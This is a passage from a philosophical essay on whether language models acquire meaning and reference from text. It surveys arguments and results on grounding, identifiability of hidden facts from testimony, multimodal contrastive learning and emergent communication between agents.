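Bender and Koller also argued that a learner who had read all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, would still never learn what the programs do when run. Critics pointed out that programmers often write tests into their code. For example, one line may set x to 3, and the next may assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so the text contains some information about what the program does. Ordinary writing contains something similar, such as the remark that this cat is the cat that Mary owns.

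Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a perfect learner could learn about meaning from assertions. Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text on either side of them. It then produces a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must use two of these representations to decide, for any context where both expressions can occur, whether they have the same value there. If this works for every language in a class, the learner can *emulate* that class.

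Their first theorem concerns "strongly transparent" languages, where each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, since "2+6" has the value 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and records the position of the first one that the oracle counts as equal to the given expression. For both "2+6" and "5+3", that string is "8", so they get the same position. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value, so the learner can emulate any strongly transparent language.

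This is less than knowing what the expressions stand for. Suppose every numeral in a language stood for twice its usual number, so that "2" meant four and "8" meant sixteen. "2+6" would still equal "8", and the learner would record the same positions as before. The doubled numbers, like Montminy's banana stimulations, preserve every fact the learner has to get right.

The second theorem does not assume strong transparency. Most programming languages lack it because they let a name have different values in different places, and English lacks it because words like "it" and "she" behave the same way. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of short programs, each of which checks whether a number *n* written in the program is less than a quantity M. The number *n* varies from one program to the next. M has the same value in all of them, but no program states it, and it may be infinite. To emulate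 the language, the learner has to know for every *n* whether "*n* is less than M" has the same value as "true".

Suppose M is infinite. The oracle always tells the learner that the two have the same value, and the learner must stop after finitely many questions. Say the largest *n* it asked about was 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and written down the same representation. But when *n* is 5,000, the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so one representation can't be right for both languages. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who has it can run every program in the family.

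They prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder. They require a learner that never makes a mistake, and don't consider one that is nearly always right. They also point out that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the value of M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

The theorem also has less to do with text than it might seem, because no finite number of observations of any kind can show that a quantity is infinite. A learner that could run the programs as often as it liked would get the same answers the oracle gave and fail in the same way. Adding a camera wouldn't help unless it showed the learner the value of M.

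*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports experiments that are closer to practice. Language models were trained on an artificial logical language, first with strong transparency, meaning that each expression's meaning is independent of context, and then without it, with everything else kept the same. Without strong transparency, the models were substantially worse at emulating meaning. This suggests that context-dependence makes meaning harder to learn from text, but it doesn't show that learning it is impossible, and the experiments used only the kind of models available in 2022.

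### Inherited reference

Other philosophers think that words can refer even if whoever produces them hasn't worked out what they mean. Saul Kripke pointed out that people whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb can still talk about him. On Kripke's picture, a name begins when somebody applies it to a person. Others pick it up, and each new speaker refers to whoever the earlier speakers referred to.

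Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* extends these chains to language models. Someone who learns a new name must keep it referring to the same bearer, usually by intending to use it as other people do. According to Koch, a model's design plays the same role, because engineers build language models to apply words the way their training texts do.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that training uses those texts as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anybody. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what Kant was saying. Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's description of itself, which he takes to be a summary of published documentation. This is thin evidence, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

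The comparison with counting seems unfair, though. Philosophers would use "and" about as often whatever they believed, but the words around "Einstein" would be very different if Einstein had spent his life as a violinist. So what a model learns depends on facts about Einstein. Koch needs more than this dependence, because tree rings don't refer to rain even though their width depends on past rainfall.

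Wheeler still thinks that a language model's answers can be true or false. A thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth because its makers designed it to, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to language models. In his view, a model that came into existence by accident, like Swampman, would produce no truths. He also finds a version of Davidson's triangle in these systems, in which the interpreter's corner emerges from statistics about posts and the shared world is "virtual". This stretches Davidson's idea a long way, because the table in his example could show the child or the teacher to be wrong, and it's unclear how a world assembled from their remarks could do that.

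In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, Green (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. He prefers an account inspired by J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied what people do by speaking. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch (2025) defends the Kripkean approach against Green.

A word can inherit its reference without anyone intending it to. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography that comes loose and blows into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare because of how the copies were produced. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, and ask whether a language model's output could refer in this way even when it contains sentences nobody has written before.

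Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, like a sentence shaped in sand by the wind. A second program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another from its data. It may turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Unlike the first program, the second reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are sensitive to features of their data in a similar way, so that much of the new text these models produce is derivatively meaningful.

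Lederman and Mahowald see a problem in names that the model makes up. Suppose a user asks for a new board game, and the model invents the rules and a name. The name can't have got its reference from the training data, because nobody there used it for this game. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation of how it refers to the game is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. They rely on interpretationism, the view of belief that DeVita criticises using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

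Davidson is counted among the sources of this view, but he would have wanted to see the machine respond to things before attributing any beliefs to it. The board game comes surprisingly close to meeting this condition, because its rules are in the conversation, where the user and the model can both respond to them, and the user can object that a move breaks rule four. A text-only model and a person therefore have something in common to talk about when the objects are made of text, but not when they are physical things such as rabbits.

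The philosopher Holger Lyre, in *Understanding AI*, treats the connection between words and things as a matter of degree. He distinguishes three kinds of grounding: functional, which comes from how words relate to one another; social, which comes from taking part in a community's use of language; and causal. He attributes only indirect causal grounding to language models, through the people who wrote the texts.

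Lyre imagines a man called Papageno who has grown up in a bare room with unlimited newspapers, books, radio and telephone, but no pictures. It would be odd to say that Papageno's words mean nothing, and Lyre thinks a language model is in essentially the same situation. Lyre then gives Papageno pictures and film, then direct perception, then a body that can act. But Papageno is better off than a language model even at the start, because he knows what it is to be hungry or cold, can hear a speaker hesitate, and can use the telephone to ask what somebody meant.

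### Giving a model something to get wrong

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a text-only model has indirect causal links to the world, but they don't think these links are enough for its internal states to represent the world. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, because smoke can't be mistaken. They argue that to represent something, a state also needs a function, acquired through learning or selection, that it can fail to perform. Natural selection favoured cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

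Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "referential grounding" for the connection between a system's internal states or words and the things they stand for. They distinguish it from links between different kinds of representation, such as a link between the word "football" and a memory of kicking. To show the difference, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect words with sights, sounds and movements better than any existing system. But like a text-only model, it would learn from records of other people's dealings with the world. They conclude that its rich connections between representations would not by themselves ground any of them.

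Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can supply the causal links between words and the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a language model adds one more link to this chain of testimony. But predicting the next word gives a model a function that concerns only text. A function that concerns the world can come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. If the people ranking the answers prefer truthful ones, a false answer is a failure by a standard outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the model has then acquired a world-involving function. They suggest more tentatively that examples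 in a prompt, or training on records of a game, might provide one too.

But human feedback doesn't settle which job the model has. The people who rank the answers reward the ones they believe are true, so when they share a mistake, training favours the mistaken answer. We could say that the model's job is to state facts and that training sometimes fails, or that its job is to say what these people believe and that training succeeds. The same difficulty arose with the two television viewers, whose reports fitted the screen better than the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière can appeal to the instructions, which call for the truth, but then the designers' intentions partly determine the model's job, as Wheeler says they do.

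Their account has the unusual consequence that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A text-only model can acquire it through human feedback. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, can't get it from that training alone, because the training checks only whether a picture and a caption belong together in the data. They say the same about the language model in SayCan, which breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, because the robot's successes and failures aren't used to train the language model. They accept that an agent in a virtual world can learn what "dax" refers to if it is rewarded for picking up the right object. Their claim is about what makes a word refer to something, while trials comparing models with and without vision measure performance.

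### Where the disagreements lie

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and adds one of his own. The second position includes Baggio and Murphy, who oppose using causal chains as a general explanation of how words refer.

| Position | What a language model's words have | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Patterns of form, without meaning | Bender and Koller |
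| 2 | Relations to other words, without reference | Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Reference, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's | Lyre |
| 4 | Reference, through chains of human communication | Koch; Lederman and Mahowald, for the text alone |
| 5 | Reference, but only after feedback from people | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Reference, through both internal structure and human communication | Søgaard |

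The table simplifies some of these positions. Lyre also relies on social grounding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some reference may be possible without human feedback. Søgaard suspects that people who take the first position actually hold the second. Language models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest, and doing that well requires representing, for instance, that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle.

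Søgaard objects to the fifth position with a case about copies. Suppose a model is already so good that feedback changes nothing in it. The versions before and after training are then identical, but on this view only the second one refers. If people share copies of both online, some copies will refer and others won't, and nobody could tell which by examining them. Søgaard finds this absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. But then they face the same difficulty as Davidson with his swamp copy.

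Søgaard objects that the fourth position admits too much. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would also have a causal connection to the people who wrote its training data. He concludes that the model's internal structure must matter as well, perhaps more for colour words and less for people's names.

### Many witnesses to an unseen world

These positions leave open how much a reader could work out from testimony alone. One way to find out is to treat writers as witnesses to events the reader can't see. Suppose several diarists each recorded, every winter for a very long period, whether a certain harbour froze, and the reader has no other information about the harbour.

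Each diarist has two unknown error rates: how often she misses a freeze, and how often she reports one that didn't happen. The base rate, the proportion of winters in which the harbour froze, is also unknown. The reader can observe how often each combination of answers occurs. Two diarists give four combinations, but only three of the frequencies are free to vary because all four add up to 1.

| Diarists | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
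| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

These counts assume that the diarists' errors are independent.

A reader with only two diaries can't work out how accurate each diarist was. Suppose the harbour froze in half the winters and each diarist was right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both would report a freeze in 41% of winters, neither would in 41%, and they would disagree in the other 18%. The figures would be the same if the first diarist had always been right and the second had been right 82% of the time, and records of more winters would not help the reader tell these cases apart. The octopus is in the same position with its two castaways.

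A third diarist changes this. Call the base rate π, and let *d*₁ be how much likelier the first diarist is to write "froze" in a winter when the harbour froze than in one when it didn't. For any two diarists, let *c* be the rate at which both write "froze" minus the rate we would expect if their answers were unrelated. Then

*c*₁₂ = π(1 − π)*d*₁*d*₂,

and similarly for the other two pairs. Combining the three equations gives

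*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃ = π(1 − π)*d*₁²,

so the reader can work out the reliability of each diarist if she knows π. To find π, she needs a fourth quantity, *t*, which measures how all three diarists' answers vary together. For each winter, she takes the amount by which each answer (1 for "froze", 0 otherwise) differs from that diarist's average, multiplies the three amounts, and averages the products over all the winters. The result satisfies

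*t*² / (*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

Suppose the harbour froze in one winter in five, and each of the three diarists was right 90% of the time. The reader finds that each diarist reports a freeze in 26% of winters, any two report one together in 17%, and all three do in 14.66%. Each *c* is then 0.17 − 0.26², or 0.1024, and *t* is about 0.049. The left side of the last equation comes to 2.25, which leaves two possible values for π, 0.2 and 0.8. If π is 0.2, the diarists were right 90% of the time. If it is 0.8, the harbour froze in four winters out of five and the diarists were wrong 90% of the time.

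So three witnesses determine everything except which hidden state is which. Dawid and Skene (1979) used the same idea to estimate how often clinicians made errors in assessing patients when nobody knew the right answers. The mathematics goes back to Kruskal's 1977 theorem about three-way tables of numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) applied it to a wide range of models with hidden variables and showed that the unknowns are generically identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, up to a swap of labels, except in special cases such as a diarist who guesses at random.

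The weather station's sensors left the same ambiguity. It is also Karla's problem on a smaller scale, since the diarists might have been right and used "froze" to mean that the water stayed open. If the reader already knew the truth about a few winters, she could tell which state was which. This is one argument for marking some statements in training data as factual.

The calculation also suggests why training on text might lead a model to represent facts it can't observe. Without the other two diaries, the best estimate of the chance that the third diarist wrote "froze" is 26%. If both of the other diarists wrote it, the estimate rises to 86%. A model that keeps track of whether the harbour froze will therefore predict the text better than one that doesn't.

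### When witnesses copy each other

Errors in real texts are often not independent, because people copy from one another. The two diarists in the earlier example were each right 90% of the time about a harbour that froze in half the winters. If a third diarist copied every entry from the second, a reader who didn't know about the copying and applied the same equations would conclude that the second and third diarists were never wrong, and that the first was right only 82% of the time. She would have mistaken the second diarist's entries for the state of the harbour, and reading about more winters wouldn't reveal the problem, because her conclusion would fit the data perfectly.

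A fourth diarist, working independently, would expose the copying. Four diarists give the reader six more numbers than she has unknowns, and if their errors are independent, the numbers must satisfy certain equations, such as *c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄ = *c*₁₄ × *c*₂₃. Here the first product is 0.0256 and the second is 0.04, so the reader would know something was wrong.

But if all the diarists relied on the harbour master, and each occasionally misheard him, his statements would be their last common cause, as the screen was for the two television viewers. Every equation would hold, and even a thousand diaries would show only what he had said. A record that reached the page by another route, such as a captain's letter about being stuck in the ice, would help, so the number of independent routes matters more than the number of writers. Text contains many records of this kind, so a text-only model is not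 limited to a single chain of testimony.

The reader of the harbour example also knows from the start that the diarists are answering the same question about the same winter. A listener with no knowledge of the language would have to work this out first. Names, dates and repeated phrases help, but they too are text. The width problem also remains. If the ferries stopped running whenever the harbour froze, and only then, the diaries could just as well be about the ferries.

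### Maps that match

A yes/no fact has only two labels to confuse, but a language model has to represent many thousands of things. It does this with long lists of numbers called vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so we can think of a model's vocabulary as a map on which related words lie close together. Researchers have compared these maps with the world and with the maps inside other models.

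Coelho Mollo and Millière report several results of this kind. Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities from the vectors of language models better than chance, and larger models gave more accurate predictions. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the arrangement of colour words in language models corresponds to a standard map of how people perceive colours. Li and colleagues (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple linear formula could convert the vectors of one kind of model into those of the other, and the vectors of larger models were arranged more similarly.

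Huh and colleagues (2024) generalised such findings into the platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality. Søgaard finds further support for convergence in work comparing different languages and different kinds of model. He cites a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues, which found very similar geometry across different text models. That study tests only part of the hypothesis, because all its models learned from text.

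The similarity between a text model and an image model could come from the world, which people both photograph and write about. It could also come from the people, who choose what to photograph or write about and group things in the same ways when they do either. The world and the people both influence both models, so agreement between the models doesn't show which of the two they are tracking.

Similar structure alone also doesn't show which item is which. Suppose a model's map has north opposite south and east opposite west, with each point equally far from its two neighbours. Rotating the map by a quarter turn or reflecting it leaves every distance the same, so there are eight ways to match its four words with the four real directions. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed language models small grids made of text characters, with a few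 examples of which direction was which. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could then name directions that were not in the examples, even when the researchers had rotated the grid. The model had learned how directions relate to each other, and it used the examples to work out which way round they went.

Newman showed in 1928 that a claim about structure alone has very little content, because almost any large enough collection of things can be arranged to fit it. Søgaard replies that this doesn't apply to language models, since their vectors come with a fixed measure of distance, and two sets of distances rarely match by accident. This is a good reply when the distances are irregular. Anyone with an atlas could probably identify ten unnamed cities from the distances between them. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries in a similar way, by matching the word vectors of two languages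 without starting from any known word pairs. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax.

The method produces a list that pairs "dog" with "Hund". Quine's linguist would have called this a translation manual, which can be perfectly correct without containing any information about animals. Matching a text model with an image model goes further, because it pairs "dog" with something that dogs helped to cause. But an image model's vectors come from patterns of light, which are proximal stimuli. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, a connection to some representation of the world, from strong reference, a connection to the world itself, and he claims empirical support only for the weak kind. If both models place wax bananas among the fruit, their maps will match just as well, and neither map will contain any sign of the mistake.

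## What cameras and other sensors add

A camera records a scene regardless of what anyone believes about it. An invented example shows how much this helps separate what a speaker believes from what her words mean.

A woman watches a signal lamp that is always either red or green. On each occasion she either says "blip" or says nothing. The lamp is red 70% of the time, and she says "blip" on 90% of the red occasions and 10% of the green ones. Someone who has only a written record of her remarks and silences will find "blip" on

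0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

of occasions. If what she does on one occasion has no bearing on the next, this figure is all the record contains. Assume that "blip" means either that the lamp is red or that it is green, and that by staying silent she denies it. The record then fits all of these readings, and many others:

| "Blip" means | The lamp is red | She says "blip" at red | She says "blip" at green | She is right |
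| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 70% of the time | 90% | 10% | 90% of the time |
| Green | 70% of the time | 90% | 10% | 10% of the time |
| Red | 66% of the time | 100% | 0% | Always |
| Green | 34% of the time | 0% | 100% | Always |

A longer record would only make the 66% more precise. The principle of charity doesn't help yet either. If we assume she is right as often as possible, we will choose one of the two readings on which she never makes a mistake, and both have the lamp's colours in the wrong proportions.

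Suppose a camera also records the lamp's colour on every occasion. It shows red with "blip" 63% of the time, red with silence 7%, green with "blip" 3% and green with silence 27%. These figures give how often the lamp is red and how often the speaker says "blip" at each colour, which rules out both readings on which she is always right. The two remaining readings are that "blip" means red and she is right 90% of the time, or that it means green and she is wrong 90% of the time. More footage can't decide between them, because both predict the same four figures. Only the assumption that speakers are mostly right favours red.

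The width problem also remains. Suppose that every red lamp she sees is round and every green one is square. "Blip" could then mean round, and she would still be right 90% of the time, so charity gives no reason to prefer colour to shape. The camera registers both features, but colour and shape vary together unless somebody, for example, puts a red bulb in a square lamp.

The example also assumed that the camera makes no mistakes. If it can make mistakes, a disagreement between the camera and the speaker doesn't show which is wrong, as with the two diarists at the harbour, and we can again interpret her words so that she is always right. In practice we usually trust the camera because we know how it works and can test it on lamps whose colour we have already checked, but that knowledge doesn't come from the footage.

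### Redness, size and their mixtures

In the examples so far, somebody has divided the lamps into red and green. A real camera supplies pixel values, and a learning system has to discover for itself that scenes vary in colour, shape and size. Machine-learning researchers call these features factors and treat them as latent variables. They call a representation disentangled if each part of it changes with only one factor.

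Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding such a representation from one kind of data without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Suppose the lamps in a collection of photographs vary independently in redness, *r*, and size, *s*, and that both follow the same bell curve around an average of zero. Define two new quantities:

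*u* = (*r* + *s*) / √2 and *v* = (*r* − *s*) / √2.

*u* and *v* also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows *u* and *v* can work out redness *r* and size *s*, so any process that produces the photographs from redness and size has a counterpart that produces exactly the same photographs from *u* and *v*. A learner might conclude that lamps differ in redness and size, or in how big-and-red and how small-and-red they are, and the photographs would fit both conclusions equally well.

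The theorem applies to two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow a bell curve. Infinitely many other sets of factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, would produce the same data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with unlimited data.

Locatello and colleagues thought the task might still be possible, because real scenes may have a structure that suits a particular method. The method's built-in preferences, or inductive biases, would then lead it to the right factors. They tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without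 already knowing the true factors.

Davidson's inborn standards of similarity are inductive biases in this sense. A child who naturally notices colour and size separately will not come up with *u* and *v*. The theorem supports Davidson's view that a creature's responses alone don't determine which features of its surroundings it is responding to. It also supports James's complaint that commentators on triangulation neglect what the creature itself contributes.

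### Two views of one scene

Suppose each photograph is paired with a remark that reports how red the lamp is but not its size. The remark matches *r* exactly, but its correlation with *u* is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, because half the variation in *u* comes from size. A system that keeps only what the photograph and the remark share will therefore keep redness and discard the mixture.

Contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP, works in roughly this way. One network turns photographs into vectors and another does the same for captions. Training moves the vectors of a photograph and its own caption closer together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that an idealised version of this method recovers the factors that two sources share and leaves out the rest, under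 these conditions:

- The shared factors have exactly the same values in both sources.
- Any other factor that affects both sources has some chance of differing between them.
- Whatever affects only one source, such as camera noise, is independent of everything else.
- Each source by itself contains enough information to work out every factor that went into it.
- The factors vary continuously, and the researcher knows how many of them the sources share.

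The researchers tested the theorem in a simulation where they controlled every factor. From the learned vectors, they could predict the shared factors with a score of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but they scored zero on factors specific to one source. They then generated pictures of objects such as cows and teapots, with captions that always included the object's shape and position. The vectors captured both well and mostly left out the object's rotation and the background colour, which the captions never included. But they also kept some information about how the captions were phrased, which should disappear according to the theorem. Daunhawer and colleagues think this happened because the phrasing came in a few fixed types and so didn't vary continuously. The theorem requires continuous variation, so it doesn't cover a lamp that is only ever red or green either.

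The theorem leaves two gaps that matter for meaning. First, it recovers shared factors only as a group. If captions report both redness and size, the learned vectors will contain both, but possibly as *u* and *v*. Second, pairing a word with a feature doesn't show that the word is true of it. A contrastive model would place "blip" close to photographs of red lamps even if the woman meant green and was nearly always wrong.

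*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026) narrows the first gap by showing that several sources can sometimes isolate each factor individually. In its example of a brain scan, a blood test and a genetic test, inflammation affects both the scan and the blood test, while other factors affect only one of the three. The result needs no labels or interventions, but it requires that causal influence between factors runs only from shared factors to factors specific to one source, and that each source shares no factors with at least one other source. Photographs and captions alone cannot meet the last requirement, because they are useful together only because they share factors.

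The sources don't all have to be present at once. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, consider a learner that has some images paired with touch readings and some touch readings paired with text, but no examples with all three. They prove that it can still recover the shared factors as a group if the pairs together give information about each of them. One pairing may reveal an object's texture and another its shape. They used this idea to add touch and three-dimensional scans to an existing model that handled text, images, video and sound.

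These theorems typically assume that each source alone is enough to work out the shared factors. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) lists as an open problem the case where only several sources together determine the shared factors, for which there seems to be no theory or working method. Davidson's case of the cow and the good model may be like this. A photograph of a convincing model can look exactly like a photograph of a cow, but the photograph, the smell and a farmer's remark might together be enough to tell whether the cow is real.

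### Captions are assertions

Daunhawer's first condition requires the shared factors to have exactly the same values in both sources. The blip example doesn't meet it, because the woman gets the lamp's colour wrong one time in ten, so the colour isn't a shared factor. More generally, the theorem guarantees recovery only of factors that are never misreported in captions. A caption is an assertion about a picture, and its writer may have been careless, mistaken or interested in something else.

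In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) model image captions that can leave a feature out or get it wrong. For example, someone might caption a picture of a large black cat "a red cat", omitting the size and misstating the colour. Cai, Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised contrastive learner ends up with vectors that depend only on the features that captions report faithfully. Adding more captions with the same faults doesn't change this.

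In their simulations, they could predict faithfully reported features almost perfectly from the vectors and omitted features hardly at all, unless the omitted features were correlated with reported ones. Real captions omit a lot. Cai and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of images with text, for 146 visual concepts. On average, each colour appeared in about 2% of captions and each kind of photo editing in about 0.01%. Two models trained on this collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions and character traits, which captions rarely mention. This doesn't show that the captions caused the difference, since emotions are also harder to see.

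The theorem applies to a learner that tries to match the two sources exactly, so it doesn't show that one error in ten makes a feature unlearnable. A model that predicts captions from pictures would learn that "blip" goes with 90% of red lamps and 10% of green ones, which accurately describes what the woman says. If her errors followed a pattern, the model would learn that too. For example, if she said "blip" at green lamps only in fog, training would reward the model for doing the same. Fog might make her mistake green for red, or "blip" might cover anything that looks reddish in the current weather. The model could predict her captions perfectly without determining which explanation is right.

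Having many caption writers averages out individual slips, but people don't all use a word in the same way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared their meaning. If two people caption the same picture differently, one of them may be wrong about what it shows, or they may mean different things by the same word.

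Data that stands in for perception may itself consist of assertions. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from his mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated codes, one for when it appears in a note and one for when somebody says it, so a model had to learn any connection between them. They then tested 100 common nouns. The models could predict the spoken word "book" more easily when the notes mentioned a book than when they mentioned a toy, and the researchers traced the effect to particular components in the middle of the network.

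Their experiment shows that ordinary next-word training can link a word for a thing to a separate note that the thing is present. But a transcriber wrote the notes, and if she mistook a diary for a book, the model would learn her mistake. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the notes with photographs, processed by a network trained only on images. The photographs don't depend on a transcriber's beliefs about what was there.

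Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, deny that photographs make an essential difference. They argue that a language model has no contact with the world, only with content that people have already connected to the world. They count a photograph of a coffee cup as such content, because people made it with their devices. In their view, Wu's models learn to match one set of representations with another. They apply the same reasoning to robots, although they accept that it remains controversial whether a sufficiently rich involvement with the world could be enough.

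This argument treats photographs and captions too much alike. If the photographer mistakes the cup for a bowl, the light from the cup still makes the same pattern on the sensor. Her beliefs do affect what she photographs, so she might lower the proportion of red lamps in a collection by preferring green ones. But if she chose lamps only by colour, the woman would still say "blip" at 90% of the red lamps in the photographs. If the objection is instead that a sensor delivers only representations, it seems to apply to people too, because a retina also passes on a pattern of light. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have experience of the world, which machines lack. Davidson, who doubted that knowledge rests on private experience, would have asked instead whether the machine responds to the cup and to other people's responses to it.

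### Agents that learn to communicate

Researchers can build something close to Davidson's triangle by having two programs develop signals for things they both see. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeats two games designed by other researchers. One program, the sender, gets two pictures of different kinds of thing, one of them marked as the target. It sends one of 100 symbols to a second program, the receiver, which must pick the target. Both earn a reward if the receiver is right, and the symbols mean nothing until the programs find a use for them.

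In the first game, both programs get the same two pictures. In the second, the receiver gets different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. If the sender's target is a beaver, the receiver has to choose a picture of another beaver. This was meant to stop the programs from relying on details of a particular picture and push them towards a symbol for beavers.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers. The table shows how often the receiver chose correctly. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

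| Trained with | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Programs that can communicate about noise this well must be relying on something other than what the pictures show. After the first game, the sender's internal arrangement of the pictures matched the receiver's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each arrangement had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input both programs had received. That input came from a network already trained to recognise kinds of objects, so the programs had lost useful information. Two photographs of avocados that were similar in the input became dissimilar for the sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical.

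When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the symbols marked a comparison between the two inputs, as if a person said "blip" for whichever picture was brighter. The two programs responded to the same inputs, and training adjusted each to the other, but they settled on an aspect of those inputs that no human would have picked, which is an extreme form of the width problem.

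The noise figures make the result look a little worse than it is. Programs trained with different pictures succeeded 83% of the time when tested on different pictures, which would be impossible if their symbols carried no information about what the pictures showed. But training succeeded in only 19 of 100 attempts in this game, compared with 96 in the easier one. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) also notes that programs in such studies usually receive their input from a fixed network trained beforehand. The results therefore concern how signals relate to that input, not how learning to communicate might change what the programs see.

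The first game also makes the distance problem worse than it was for the child and the teacher. Both programs receive identical data, so the last common cause of their responses is a computer file, not a beaver or a table.

Robots with separate cameras are more like the child and the teacher. In the Talking Heads experiment, which the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels began in the late 1990s, pairs of steerable cameras looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Software agents took turns controlling the cameras. One agent chose a shape and gave a word for it, and the other pointed its camera at the shape it matched to that word. If the match was wrong, the first agent indicated the right shape, and both adjusted their vocabularies. Over many rounds, the agents came to share words that none had started with.

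The two cameras had different views, so the agents could not succeed by matching pixels, and the shapes on the board connected their responses. But two agents could succeed with a word while attaching it to different features. If the shape on the left was also the large one, an agent that used the word for things on the left and an agent that used it for large things would pick out the same shape. They would discover the difference only when they came across a small shape on the left. Steels's agents could correct each other, so they had more of what Davidson required than the programs with the pictures did. Unlike a person, though, they could not say which feature they had meant.

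### Models with and without vision

Agents that start from nothing can learn only from each other, whereas today's models learn human words from large amounts of text. Researchers can test whether adding images improves these models' grasp of those words.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings from earlier surveys. The scales included how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by sight or touch, and how much it involves moving the hands. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that had little to do with the senses, less close on sensory scales, and least close on movement scales. Models also trained on images agreed with people better on scales related to vision.

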